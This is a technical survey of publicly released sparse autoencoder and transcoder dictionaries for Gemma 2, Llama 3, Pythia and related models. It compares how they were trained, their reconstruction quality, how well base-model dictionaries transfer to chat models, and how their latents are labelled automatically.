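A token's position in the text has a smaller effect on reconstruction error. In the middle layer of the 9B model, the error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention dictionaries it was nearly flat after 100 tokens, while for MLP dictionaries it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Residual-stream error kept rising for longer before levelling off. Tests on very short prompts will therefore understate a dictionary's error on ordinary text.

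L0 counts every active latent equally, but some matter much more than others for the model's next prediction. Lieberum and colleagues estimated each active latent's effect on the output score of the correct next token, and converted the sizes of these effects into shares p that add up to 1. They then calculated

r = e^S(p) / L0

where S(p) is the entropy of the shares and L0 is the number of latents active on that token. If 100 latents are active and r is 0.5, the effect is spread about as widely as it would be over 50 equally important latents. The effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, most clearly on the residual stream. This is a reason to prefer a sparser dictionary when the aim is to explain a prediction with a short list of latents, though a sparser dictionary also has a larger error.

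JumpReLU latents were about as easy to interpret as those from TopK and Gated dictionaries in an earlier study that the report reproduces. The study used dictionaries of 131K latents for layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. People rated latents, and a language model tried to predict activations from written explanations; neither test showed much difference between the three types. Like TopK dictionaries, Gemma Scope has a cluster of latents that are active extremely often, so ranking latents by frequency has the same problem here as in OpenAI's suite.

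Users can halve the memory the dictionaries take up, with almost no loss of accuracy, by running them in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The team trained everything at 32-bit precision, but the trade-off between L0 and delta loss was practically the same when they ran both the dictionaries and the model in bfloat16. The memory saving matters most for circuit analysis, which may need dictionaries for many layers in memory at once. The 131K residual-stream dictionaries for all 42 layers of the 9B model take up about 158 GB at 32-bit precision and 79 GB in bfloat16.

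The transcoders are the weakest part of the suite by this measure. At the same L0, they increased the model's loss more than the ordinary MLP SAEs did, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to Gemma's more complicated type of MLP, that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, that other training details may affect them differently, or that one of the two implementations may contain errors. Nobody had determined which explanation was right, so the result is weak evidence against transcoders in general.

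Gemma 2 normalises the vector before each MLP and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The team trained the transcoders on the normalised vector without the gains, which it had moved into the MLP's own weights. Anyone running the transcoders needs to make the same change, or the inputs will differ from those used in training. In TransformerLens, a library for reading a model's internal activity, the option `fold_ln=True` does this.

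### Base-model dictionaries on the chat model

Most people use the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, but nearly all of the Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on the base versions. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, the model card for those trained on an instruction-tuned version, reports that they were only marginally better and that the base ones should be enough in many cases.

Lieberum and colleagues tested this at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the instruction data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then reconstructed the activations on those responses with both the base and the chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries increased the loss by almost as little as the chat ones. The gap in FVU was larger, so the base dictionaries did capture less of the activations.

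The team hypothesizes that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little influence on the next token. Missing those features would worsen FVU but hardly change the loss. This is a gap for researchers studying chat behaviour, who may be looking for those features.

The comparison is also limited because neither kind of dictionary learned from real conversations. The team trained the chat dictionaries on the same web documents as the base ones, with Gemma's formatting for a user's message placed before each document and the marker for the model's reply after it. The small difference between the dictionaries therefore shows that the change of model matters little on such text, but not how much better a dictionary trained on actual chats would be.

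In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way to prepare training text, joining unrelated documents into fixed-length blocks, is harmful for instruction-tuned models because attention between the unrelated contexts adds noise to training. Their method processes each conversation separately, and they report substantially better reconstruction and more interpretable latents. A base dictionary may still transfer well, even if one designed for chat would be better.

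Results on the user's part of the conversation are harder to interpret because replacing the activations with a base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes lowered the chat model's loss there. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning trains a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type. A low delta loss on user messages is therefore poor evidence of a good dictionary. They also tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse, so it does not solve the L0 mismatch that users of the dictionaries have noticed.

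Kissane and colleagues, whom Lieberum and colleagues cite, had already reported in 2024 that base dictionaries usually transfer to chat models. An exception was the first Gemma 2B, whose dictionaries did not transfer to its chat version, which has weights that differ unusually strongly from the base model's. Even in models where transfer works, dictionaries can fail on the few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the one that marks the start of a text. A little further training can fix this. For Mistral 7B, another open model, training a base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

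Other researchers tested Gemma Scope on the 2B chat model in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). On 409,000 tokens of web text, replacing activations with a reconstruction increased the loss by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat model. The two increases are close, which supports transfer in the sense that the dictionary does about as well on the chat model as on the base model, but both are high. An increase of 0.86 means that the probability of the correct token falls by more than half on (geometric) average, compared with about a tenth for the layer-12 dictionary on Neuronpedia. A sparser dictionary or the inclusion of the start token might explain the difference.

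Chat formatting tokens need particular care because the dictionaries may reconstruct them poorly. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) applies a 16K dictionary for layer 21 to the 2B chat model and reports a relative reconstruction error of 0.18 overall. On the last formatting token before the reply, however, the error was 0.87 of the variance, compared with 0.34 on ordinary content tokens. The check used only five prompts, three of them identical, so the exact values mean little. The problem is still plausible, since the base model's training text would rarely contain chat markers. It also matters because the model chooses the first word of its answer at that position.

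Transfer from the base model to the tuned model may also fail in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested it on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from the base and instruction-tuned versions affected the tuned model almost identically, except at the deepest layer tested, where their effects clearly differed. This result may not hold for Gemma, because the two models work so differently. Gemma Scope's own comparison can't rule out a similar failure in the last ten layers, because the suite has no chat dictionaries after layer 31 of 42. Google trained a chat version of every base-model dictionary for the successor suite, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

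## Llama Scope: 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B

Gemma Scope depended on training text and storage that few groups outside Google could match. In October 2024, OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, and its partners published a suite that also covers every layer of a modern model, but they used public text and stored no activations. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers.

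Each of the model's 32 layers has dictionaries for four positions: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the MLP transcoder. Each position has one dictionary with 32,768 latents (32K) and one with 131,072 (128K), which makes 256 dictionaries in total. Together, the dictionaries have about 21 million latents and 172 billion parameters, over twenty times as many parameters as the model.

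OpenMOSS trained transcoders for every layer of the 8B model at both widths, while Google's Gemma Scope has them only for its 2B model and only at 16K. However, Llama Scope has just one dictionary for each combination, so users cannot choose a sparsity level, and it has none for the chat model.

OpenMOSS's model card, *Llama Scope*, explains the file names. L15R-8x is the residual-stream dictionary for layer 15 with an expansion factor of 8, and the letters A, M and TC stand for the other three positions. The card calls L15R the 15th residual stream, but it is probably the sixteenth, because L23R in a later OpenMOSS suite corresponds to `blocks.23`, according to Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, and that numbering starts at zero.

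OpenMOSS released Llama Scope under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. The weights are in eight repositories. At least one of these, Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x*, showed no licence in early 2025, but the licence on the front page presumably covers them all. Meta distributes Llama 3.1 8B under its own licence.

### Three changes to TopK training

OpenMOSS started from OpenAI's TopK method and first changed how it ranks latents. Ordinary TopK ranks them by their activations f_i, but the size of a latent's contribution to the reconstruction also depends on the length of its decoder column d_i. The team therefore ranked latents by

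f_i · ‖d_i‖

Suppose one latent has an activation of 2.0 and a column of length 0.5, so it would add a vector of length 1.0. Another has an activation of 1.5 and a column of length 1, so it would add a vector of length 1.5. If only one can be kept, ordinary TopK keeps the first because its activation is higher, while the new rule keeps the second because it adds a longer vector. The reasoning is sound, but the experimental evidence for this change is weak because He, Shu and colleagues suspect a bug in the baseline they compared it with.

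The team also reduced K gradually over the first 10% of training steps. Starting with a large K lets more latents learn useful features before the limit tightens to a few active latents at a time. The slow rise of the sparsity penalty in Gemma Scope's training has a similar effect.

After training, the team converted each dictionary to JumpReLU by replacing the TopK rule with a fixed threshold. Under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on all the others. With K = 50, a latent with a weighted activation of 0.8 would be active on a token where 30 other latents exceed that value, but inactive on a token where 60 do. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, it would be active on both.

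The threshold also means that monitoring a single latent takes much less computation. A user needs only that latent's encoder row and bias, plus the threshold, and does about 4,096 multiplications per token. Under TopK, the user would have to compute every latent to find the largest, which takes about 537 million multiplications per token in a 128K dictionary.

### Public text, 16-bit precision and one GPU

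| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | SlimPajama (public) | Google's own |
| Precision | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
| Activations | Not stored | About 20 PiB on disk |
| Tokens per dictionary | Not stated | 4, 8 or 16 billion |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU is enough | TPUv3 and TPUv5p chips |
| Files per combination | One | Four or five on average |

SlimPajama is a public collection of 627 billion tokens from Cerebras. Anyone can train a competing dictionary on the same text, which is impossible with Gemma Scope. But SlimPajama may be a worse match for its model than Gemma Scope's text is, because Google could draw on its own pretraining data, while Meta has not published Llama's. If a topic is common in Meta's data but rare in SlimPajama, Llama may have features for it that the dictionaries miss.

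The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Gemma Scope's trained dictionaries run well in it, but that doesn't show whether 16-bit precision is also harmless during training.

According to the paper's appendix, one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, is enough to train a dictionary. A rough memory estimate supports this. Llama takes up about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. A 128K dictionary adds 2.1 GB, or about 9 GB with its gradients and the two running averages that a typical optimiser keeps. The total is about 25 GB, and even the smaller version of the A100 has 40 GB.

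The team estimated that saving the activations in advance would have taken about 2 TB. At 8,192 bytes per vector, that is enough for about 244 million vectors, which is plausible for one position in one layer but far too few for the whole model.

He, Shu and colleagues do not state the number of training tokens, the total compute or the size of the whole suite. The size works out to about 344 GB at 16-bit precision, or 687 GB at 32-bit. If each dictionary was trained on 800 million tokens, the number OpenMOSS used in two later projects, training all 256 would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for Gemma Scope's released files.

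As with Gemma Scope, generating the activations could easily have taken more compute than training on them, unless the team trained several dictionaries from each run of the model. Running Llama up to the layer a dictionary is trained on takes about 8 billion operations per token on average, while training takes about 1.6 billion for a 32K dictionary and 6.4 billion for a 128K one.

### What the evaluations found

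The dictionaries reached an L0 of about 50, compared with about 150 for a ReLU baseline, and reconstructed the activations as well or better. A list of 50 latents is much easier to read than one of 150. However, this comparison is only weak evidence that the three changes helped, because Gao and colleagues had already found that ordinary TopK beats ReLU.

About 10% of the latents the team sampled were uninterpretable. The team also compared what dictionaries of the two widths had learned, and found a latent for Brexit only in the wider one.

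On documents of 8,192 tokens, much longer than the training texts, reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 rose from 50 to 55. An FVU of 0.25, for example, would become 0.28. L0 could rise only because the threshold was fixed; TopK would have kept 50 latents on every token. Both increases are small, so the dictionaries should remain usable on long documents. However, both figures are averages, and the error may be higher in some parts of a document than in others.

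The team also replaced the activations at layer 15 with their reconstruction, in both the base model and the chat model. The loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 15% and 9%, respectively. He, Shu and colleagues decline to conclude that the dictionary fits the chat model better than the base model, on which it was trained. Their caution seems right, because a chat model may already predict ordinary text less well, which would leave its loss less room to rise. The result is still consistent with Gemma Scope's finding that dictionaries trained on base models usually transfer to chat models.

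### Why so many attention latents are inactive

The model card advises against using the 128K attention-output dictionaries, which make up 32 of the 256, because many of their latents are inactive. OpenMOSS and Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia had both seen the same problem in GPT-2 small. It occurred with both the attention layer's output and the separate heads' outputs before the final linear map, so training on the latter, as Gemma Scope does, would not have avoided it. OpenMOSS suggested that attention outputs might contain too few features to fill a wide dictionary, but was not certain.

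*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), a later paper from OpenMOSS, gives a more specific explanation. It uses Llama Scope's framework and training text to compare the number of dead latents at each site with the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. The attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers had a lower effective rank and more dead latents than the other sites.

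A low rank could cause this because latents start in random directions. If the activations varied in only 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have on average only a quarter of its squared length in the subspace where they vary, and the rest would detect nothing. The proposed remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the latents inside that subspace.

Attention outputs differ from the other sites in more than their rank, so a correlation between low rank and dead latents across sites could have another cause. The last two MLP layers make it more convincing that low rank is the cause, because they are not attention outputs but also have low rank and many dead latents. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the page for the group's public training library, makes the stronger claim that the low-rank structure is the key cause.

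### Dictionaries for a reasoning model

OpenMOSS released its next suite in February 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*. It covers a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning generated by its much larger model R1. The repository, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, has three folders, one for each set of training text. Judging by the folder names, one set has 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, another has 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset of maths problems with worked reasoning, and the third has 400 million tokens of each.

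The layer-23 dictionary on Neuronpedia has 32,768 latents for the residual stream, stored at 32-bit precision. A dictionary of that size takes up about 1.07 GB, and the repository is 103 GB, enough for 96 of them, so it probably has one for each of the 32 layers in each of the three mixes. Comparing the mixes would be a good way to test whether a dictionary needs to be trained on reasoning text to capture how a model reasons, since the model and the width stay the same. The repository contains no results from such a test. The licence is again Apache 2.0, and the README is only 31 bytes long.

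### Dictionaries of attention heads

An SAE trained on an attention output can show which features the layer wrote, but its encoder does not show which earlier tokens they came from. The model's attention heads are hard to use for this because many have no clear function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that heads are in superposition much as neurons are, so that one head does several jobs and one job is spread over several heads.

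Their method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), replaces an attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. Each one reads a single number v_j from every token j up to the current one, weights these numbers by its attention A_ij, and adds them up:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The head then writes the result to the residual stream along one fixed direction. Only the heads with the largest z do this, as in a TopK dictionary. Training minimises the difference between the heads' output and the real layer's output. Because z is a sum over tokens, a user can see exactly how much each token contributed to it.

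OpenMOSS trained Lorsa on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and of Pythia-160M, a small research model from EleutherAI, and released the weights. It used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama for each model. In Llama, each layer has about 32,000 Lorsa heads in place of 32 ordinary attention heads, with 128 active per token. The Lorsa heads share attention patterns in groups of 128 to save parameters, but each replacement layer still has eight times as many as the original.

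Some of the heads for arithmetic are easy to understand. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

The evidence that Lorsa heads are interpretable in general is more limited, and comes only from Pythia. In 24 automatically scored, layer-by-layer comparisons with SAEs of the same size, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. This suggests they are about equally interpretable, so the main reason to use Lorsa is that it shows where information came from. He, Wang and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread across several of the original heads, which supports their superposition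 hypothesis.

In 2026 OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model, where sparse components replace both the attention and the MLPs. The release is called Llama Scope 2, although its model is Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* entry lists 16K Lorsa heads for one layer, and judging by the name, 64 are active at a time.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia can now draw circuit diagrams for Llama 3.1 8B. Diagrams made with transcoders alone take the attention patterns as given. The new diagrams also show which features at two positions contributed most to a Lorsa head's attention from one to the other, so a user can trace why the model attended to a particular earlier word.

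## EleutherAI's dictionaries and transcoders for Llama 3 and Pythia

EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that began as an online community of volunteers and is best known for training open language models. It has released dictionaries as it trained them, in well over a dozen Hugging Face repositories, whereas Google and OpenMOSS each planned a suite that covers a model evenly. EleutherAI's repositories differ in which part of the model the dictionaries were trained on, how wide the dictionaries are and how well they are documented. A few have no description.

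### Dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models

EleutherAI has published four sets for Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all under the MIT licence. It trained them on RedPajama, a public text collection made to resemble the training data of the first Llama models.

| Set | Where | Latents | Training text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first | Residual stream | 131,072 | RedPajama | Not stated |
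| Llama 3 8B, v2 | Token embeddings; residual stream at layer 24 and odd layers 1 to 29 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2 | About 8.5 billion at layer 24, fewer elsewhere |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | MLP outputs, layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2 | About 8.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | Residual stream and MLP outputs, layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | RedPajama v2 | About 8.5 billion |

The card for the first set, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, has no token count, value of K or list of layers. The "32x" in the name is the expansion factor, which gives 131,072 latents. Each file is 2.15 GB, compared with 4.3 GB in the second set, so EleutherAI probably saved the first at 16-bit precision and the second at 32-bit.

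According to EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, only the layer-24 dictionary in the second set completed its training, and the other 16 are checkpoints from step 7,000 of a longer run. EleutherAI uploaded those checkpoints on 12 July 2024 and said it would update them, but its file list had no newer versions ten months later. The card has no batch size, so the number of training tokens is uncertain. If the run used the settings in the training library's sample command (131,072 tokens per step on eight GPUs), 7,000 steps would be about 0.9 billion tokens, or a ninth of the planned total. Comparisons between layer 24 and the other layers would therefore partly reflect different amounts of training.

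For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI's six dictionaries are few next to the 256 in Llama Scope. Four of them are twice as wide as anything in that suite, however, and they also let the user choose K. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* describes training with the MultiTopK loss, which Gao and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for overfitting to one K. It computes the reconstruction at more than one value of K and adds up the errors:

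loss = L(K) + L(4K) / 8

Gao and colleagues used this version, where L(K) is the reconstruction error with K active latents. Because the weaker latents also have to improve the reconstruction when more are allowed, the dictionary stays usable over a range of K. Neuronpedia has pages for one of these dictionaries under *29-eleuther_gp-res-262k* but doesn't give its configuration, so users have to get the settings from Hugging Face.

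### Training without stored activations

EleutherAI's training library, documented in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, stores no activations on disk. It runs the language model on each batch of text, trains the dictionaries on the resulting activations, and then discards the activations. For Gemma Scope, Google stored about 20 PiB of activations on disk.

For Llama 3 8B, the saving in storage is about 70 TB for one layer (8.5 billion activation vectors at 16-bit precision) and about 1.2 PB for the 17 positions in the v2 set. Few non-profits could keep that much data on fast disks.

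In exchange, every new training run has to compute the model's activations again. Llama 3 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token, and training a 131K dictionary takes about 6.4 billion. Trying a second value of K at one layer therefore takes about 22 billion operations per token, three and a half times what it would take with stored activations. EleutherAI acknowledges that its approach slows experiments with different settings.

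The extra compute is a smaller share of the total when one run covers many layers, because a single pass through the model supplies activations for all of them. With 16 dictionaries training at once, running the model takes only about 13% of the total compute. Training on the fly is therefore a sensible way to cover many layers at one setting, but a poor choice for a group that wants to try many settings on a single layer.

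Memory then becomes the main difficulty. By default, the library puts a copy of every dictionary on every GPU. A 131K dictionary takes up about 17 GB during training at 32-bit precision, including its gradients and the optimiser's two running averages, so 16 of them would need about 275 GB on each GPU. The library can instead assign different layers to each GPU. With two dictionaries per GPU and the model loaded at 8-bit precision, each GPU needs about 42 GB, which is consistent with EleutherAI's figure of at most 48 GB per GPU for a sample run on eight GPUs.

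Having the model present during training also allows an experimental option that stored activations alone could not support. This option replaces the real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and trains the dictionary on the model's final predictions, so the dictionary learns to preserve what affects the output.

### Why Pythia is useful

Pythia is a family of small language models that EleutherAI trained for research. Its training text is public, unlike Llama's. EleutherAI's *pythia-70m* identifies this text as the Pile, an 825 GiB collection that EleutherAI created, and explains how to download versions of the model saved at various points in training.

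A researcher who finds an interesting latent can therefore search the model's training data for passages that activate it. They can then load an earlier checkpoint, such as step 3,000 of 143,000, and check whether the same direction is already there. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a dictionary trained on the final model may fit an early checkpoint badly even if that checkpoint represents the concept in another direction.

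| Model | Where | Latents | Expansion factor | Tokens | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MLP outputs and residual stream | 32,768 | 64 | 8.2 billion | MIT |
| Pythia 160M | MLP outputs and residual stream, all 12 layers | 32,768 | 43 | 8.2 billion | MIT |
| Pythia 410M | Includes MLP outputs | 65,536 | 64 | Not stated | None shown |
| Pythia 70M, deduplicated | Includes the residual stream | 32,768 | 64 | Not stated | None shown |

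"Deduplicated" means EleutherAI trained the language model on the Pile after removing repeated documents. There is a similar set for the deduplicated 160M model.

The model cards are incomplete even for the better documented sets. The card for *sae-pythia-160m-32k* mentions only MLP outputs, although the repository also has a residual-stream dictionary for each layer. The configuration file for *sae-pythia-70m-32k* lists an expansion factor of 32, but the stated 32,768 latents for a 512-dimensional vector would give a factor of 64. The latent count is presumably correct.

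Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tabulates several of these dictionaries and records no stated token budget for the deduplicated 70M set. The budget cannot be inferred from reconstruction quality. At layers 3 and 4, the deduplicated dictionaries have FVUs of 0.126 and 0.164, close to the 0.125 and 0.148 of the ordinary 70M ones. But Li's own dictionaries, trained on only 200 million activations, had FVUs of about 0.109 and 0.155, with half as many latents and twice as many active at a time.

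Li's main result is a problem with using TopK dictionaries to trace circuits. An attribution graph uses gradients to predict how changing one latent will affect latents in the next layer, and it assumes that the same latents stay active. Li tested this assumption on five pairs of EleutherAI's Pythia dictionaries from adjacent layers. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. Many inactive latents are just below the cutoff, so a small increase activates one, and its value jumps from zero to near the cutoff.

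On one Pythia 70M pair, the graph's median error in predicting the change in the latents was 0.739 times the size of the true change. Li's alternative, which predicts the new score of every latent and then picks the top K again, reduced this error to 0.121. But it was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting how the change would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

### Labelling millions of latents automatically

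A dictionary with 262,144 latents is of little use without labels, and that is too many to write by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents delphi, an open pipeline that uses a language model to write and check the labels.

The pipeline first runs the dictionary over 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2 and records where each latent is active. It then prompts Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for a short description of each latent, based on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. This costs about $200 per million latents, so labeling the 30 million latents of Gemma Scope would cost about $6,000.

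If the model is given only excerpts with the strongest activations, it writes concise, specific labels that often fail on weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole activation range produce labels that cover more cases but are sometimes too broad to be informative. Because the excerpts are short, the labels also miss patterns that depend on longer context.

Checking a label takes far more compute than writing it. In the older method, simulation, a model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that a latent is inactive nearly all the time, so a good label mainly needs to distinguish passages where the latent is active from passages where it isn't. They therefore proposed tests that need less compute and compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels.

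| Test | Task | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Measure whether the label makes active passages easier to predict | Not stated | 0.34 |
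| Embedding | Compare numerical representations of label and passage | About $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs assume that Llama 70B does the scoring on 100 passages per latent. Fuzzing agreed with people best and cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. Running both fuzzing and detection still costs about 1.3 cents per latent, about 60 times the cost of the label. Doing so for all of Gemma Scope would cost nearly $380,000, so most users will have to check a sample.

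The two tests are more informative together. A label such as "the word 'return'" may score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but poorly on detection if the latent activates on that word only in some contexts.

On a test set of more than 500 latents, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as human labels. Wider dictionaries scored better than narrower ones, and all of them scored well above individual neurons. Paulo and Belrose later compared training runs with different random seeds to study whether a second run would find the same latents, which a good score does not show.

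Some latents get poor labels because their activations have no simple pattern in the text, although their effect on the model's output does. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. It scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would give 0.5. For such cases the team added intervention scoring, which measures how much easier a label z is to predict after reading text that the model wrote under the intervention:

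S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | normal text)]

A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, which would be easy to label, so the team compared interventions of equal strength. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some latents that seem meaningless are better understood by their effect on the model's output.

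The team also found that a latent can look dead because of the text used to test it. In Gemma Scope's 131K dictionaries for the 9B model, 15% of latents in an average layer never activated on the RedPajama sample, but only 1% failed to activate on a version of the Pile, which is closer to Gemma Scope's training text.

Paulo and colleagues released their labels together with Neuronpedia. The labels cover three groups of Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model and EleutherAI's 262K-latent dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B.

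### Transcoders compared with SAEs

An SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder for the same MLP predict the same vector, so they can be compared fairly. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both kinds on the same model and data and compared how well automatic labels described their latents. They used Pythia models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and found the transcoder latents significantly more interpretable.

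They also introduced the skip transcoder, in which the matrix W_skip computes the roughly linear part of the MLP's output. This adds few parameters. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, W_skip has about 4 million parameters, while a dictionary of 131,072 latents has 537 million. The skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error, and their latents were just as interpretable.

The drawback is that whatever passes through W_skip is unlabeled. A user can still calculate where W_skip maps any given direction, but if it contributes much of the prediction, the list of active latents describes less completely what the MLP did.

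The evidence does not fully support the title. Results were mixed in additional tests of probing, which uses latents to predict a known property of the text, and of absorption, where a general latent fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. Some of the transcoders' advantage could also come from the main measure. Their latents are computed from the MLP's input, while an SAE's latents are computed from its output and might more often be of the "reputation" kind, which ordinary labels describe poorly.

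The result is consistent with Gemma Scope's finding that transcoders increased the model's loss more than MLP SAEs did, since labels can be accurate even when the reconstruction is worse. Researchers still need SAEs to read the residual stream at a single point.

### Releases since 2025

In January 2025, EleutherAI uploaded SAEs and skip transcoders for two small models, according to its collection page. The Llama 3.2 1B pair has 131,072 latents per dictionary and no model cards. These are probably the dictionaries from the transcoder comparison paper, so that paper is the best guide to their training.

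The other model is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from R1. EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* describes 65,536 latents for each of the first 15 MLPs, though the repository has folders for 16 of the model's 28 layers. EleutherAI trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and released them under the MIT licence. The FVU ranges from 0.01 to 0.37, so a user should measure the error at a given layer before relying on its transcoder. Web pages contain little of the long step-by-step reasoning that distinguishes this model, so the transcoders may have missed latents specific to it. The repository includes the optimiser's saved state, which would help anyone continuing the training on other text.

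EleutherAI's later uploads look more like experiments than suites. *skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x* is for a very small model from Hugging Face. EleutherAI trained it on 1 billion tokens with signum, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient and so keeps one running average per weight instead of the usual two. The model card does not give K or the layers. EleutherAI has also added transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B with and without the skip path. The version without it, *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20*, has no model card.

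## Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

Goodfire, a company founded to sell interpretability tools, made its dictionaries for a product, whereas the suites described so far came out of research projects. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, the company had raised $7 million in seed funding to turn research on sparse autoencoders into something developers could use with open models. In September 2024 it put a chat interface online where anyone could adjust the latents of Llama 3 8B. In December it launched Ember, a paid API that let developers read and change the latents of Llama 3.3 70B, which ran on Goodfire's machines. At the launch, Goodfire named Rakuten and Apollo Research among Ember's users and promised to publish the dictionaries behind it within weeks, which it did on 10 January 2025.

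The product needed one dictionary per model that was good for steering a chatbot, and that is what Goodfire released.

### The two Llama dictionaries

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Residual stream, layer 19 of 32 | Residual stream, layer 50 of 80 |
| Latents | Not stated | About 65,536 |
| L0 | 91 | 121 |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
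| Latents removed | About 30% | About 3.5% |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License |

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives the layers and L0 but no width, token count, FVU or delta loss. The width of the 70B dictionary can be estimated from its file size. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* has a single 4.3 GB weight file at 32-bit precision, and the model's activation vector has 8,192 entries, so the file has room for about 65,536 latents (an expansion factor of 8). Neuronpedia has a page for latent 65,445, which is consistent with this estimate.

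The licences are more restrictive than those of the other suites. Anyone who uses the 70B or 8B dictionary agrees to Meta's terms for the model, including its acceptable use rules, whereas OpenMOSS released its dictionaries for the same 8B model family under Apache 2.0.

Goodfire chose to train its dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots, while working on the September 2024 preview. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries trained on web text, or on a model without chat training, had interesting latents but worked less well in a chat application. Goodfire conjectures that many of the latents that control a chat model's behaviour are active on the special formatting tokens of a conversation, which web text lacks. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries for chat models were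 only marginally better than those for base models, but this does not conflict with Goodfire's finding, because they trained both on web documents and mostly measured reconstruction.

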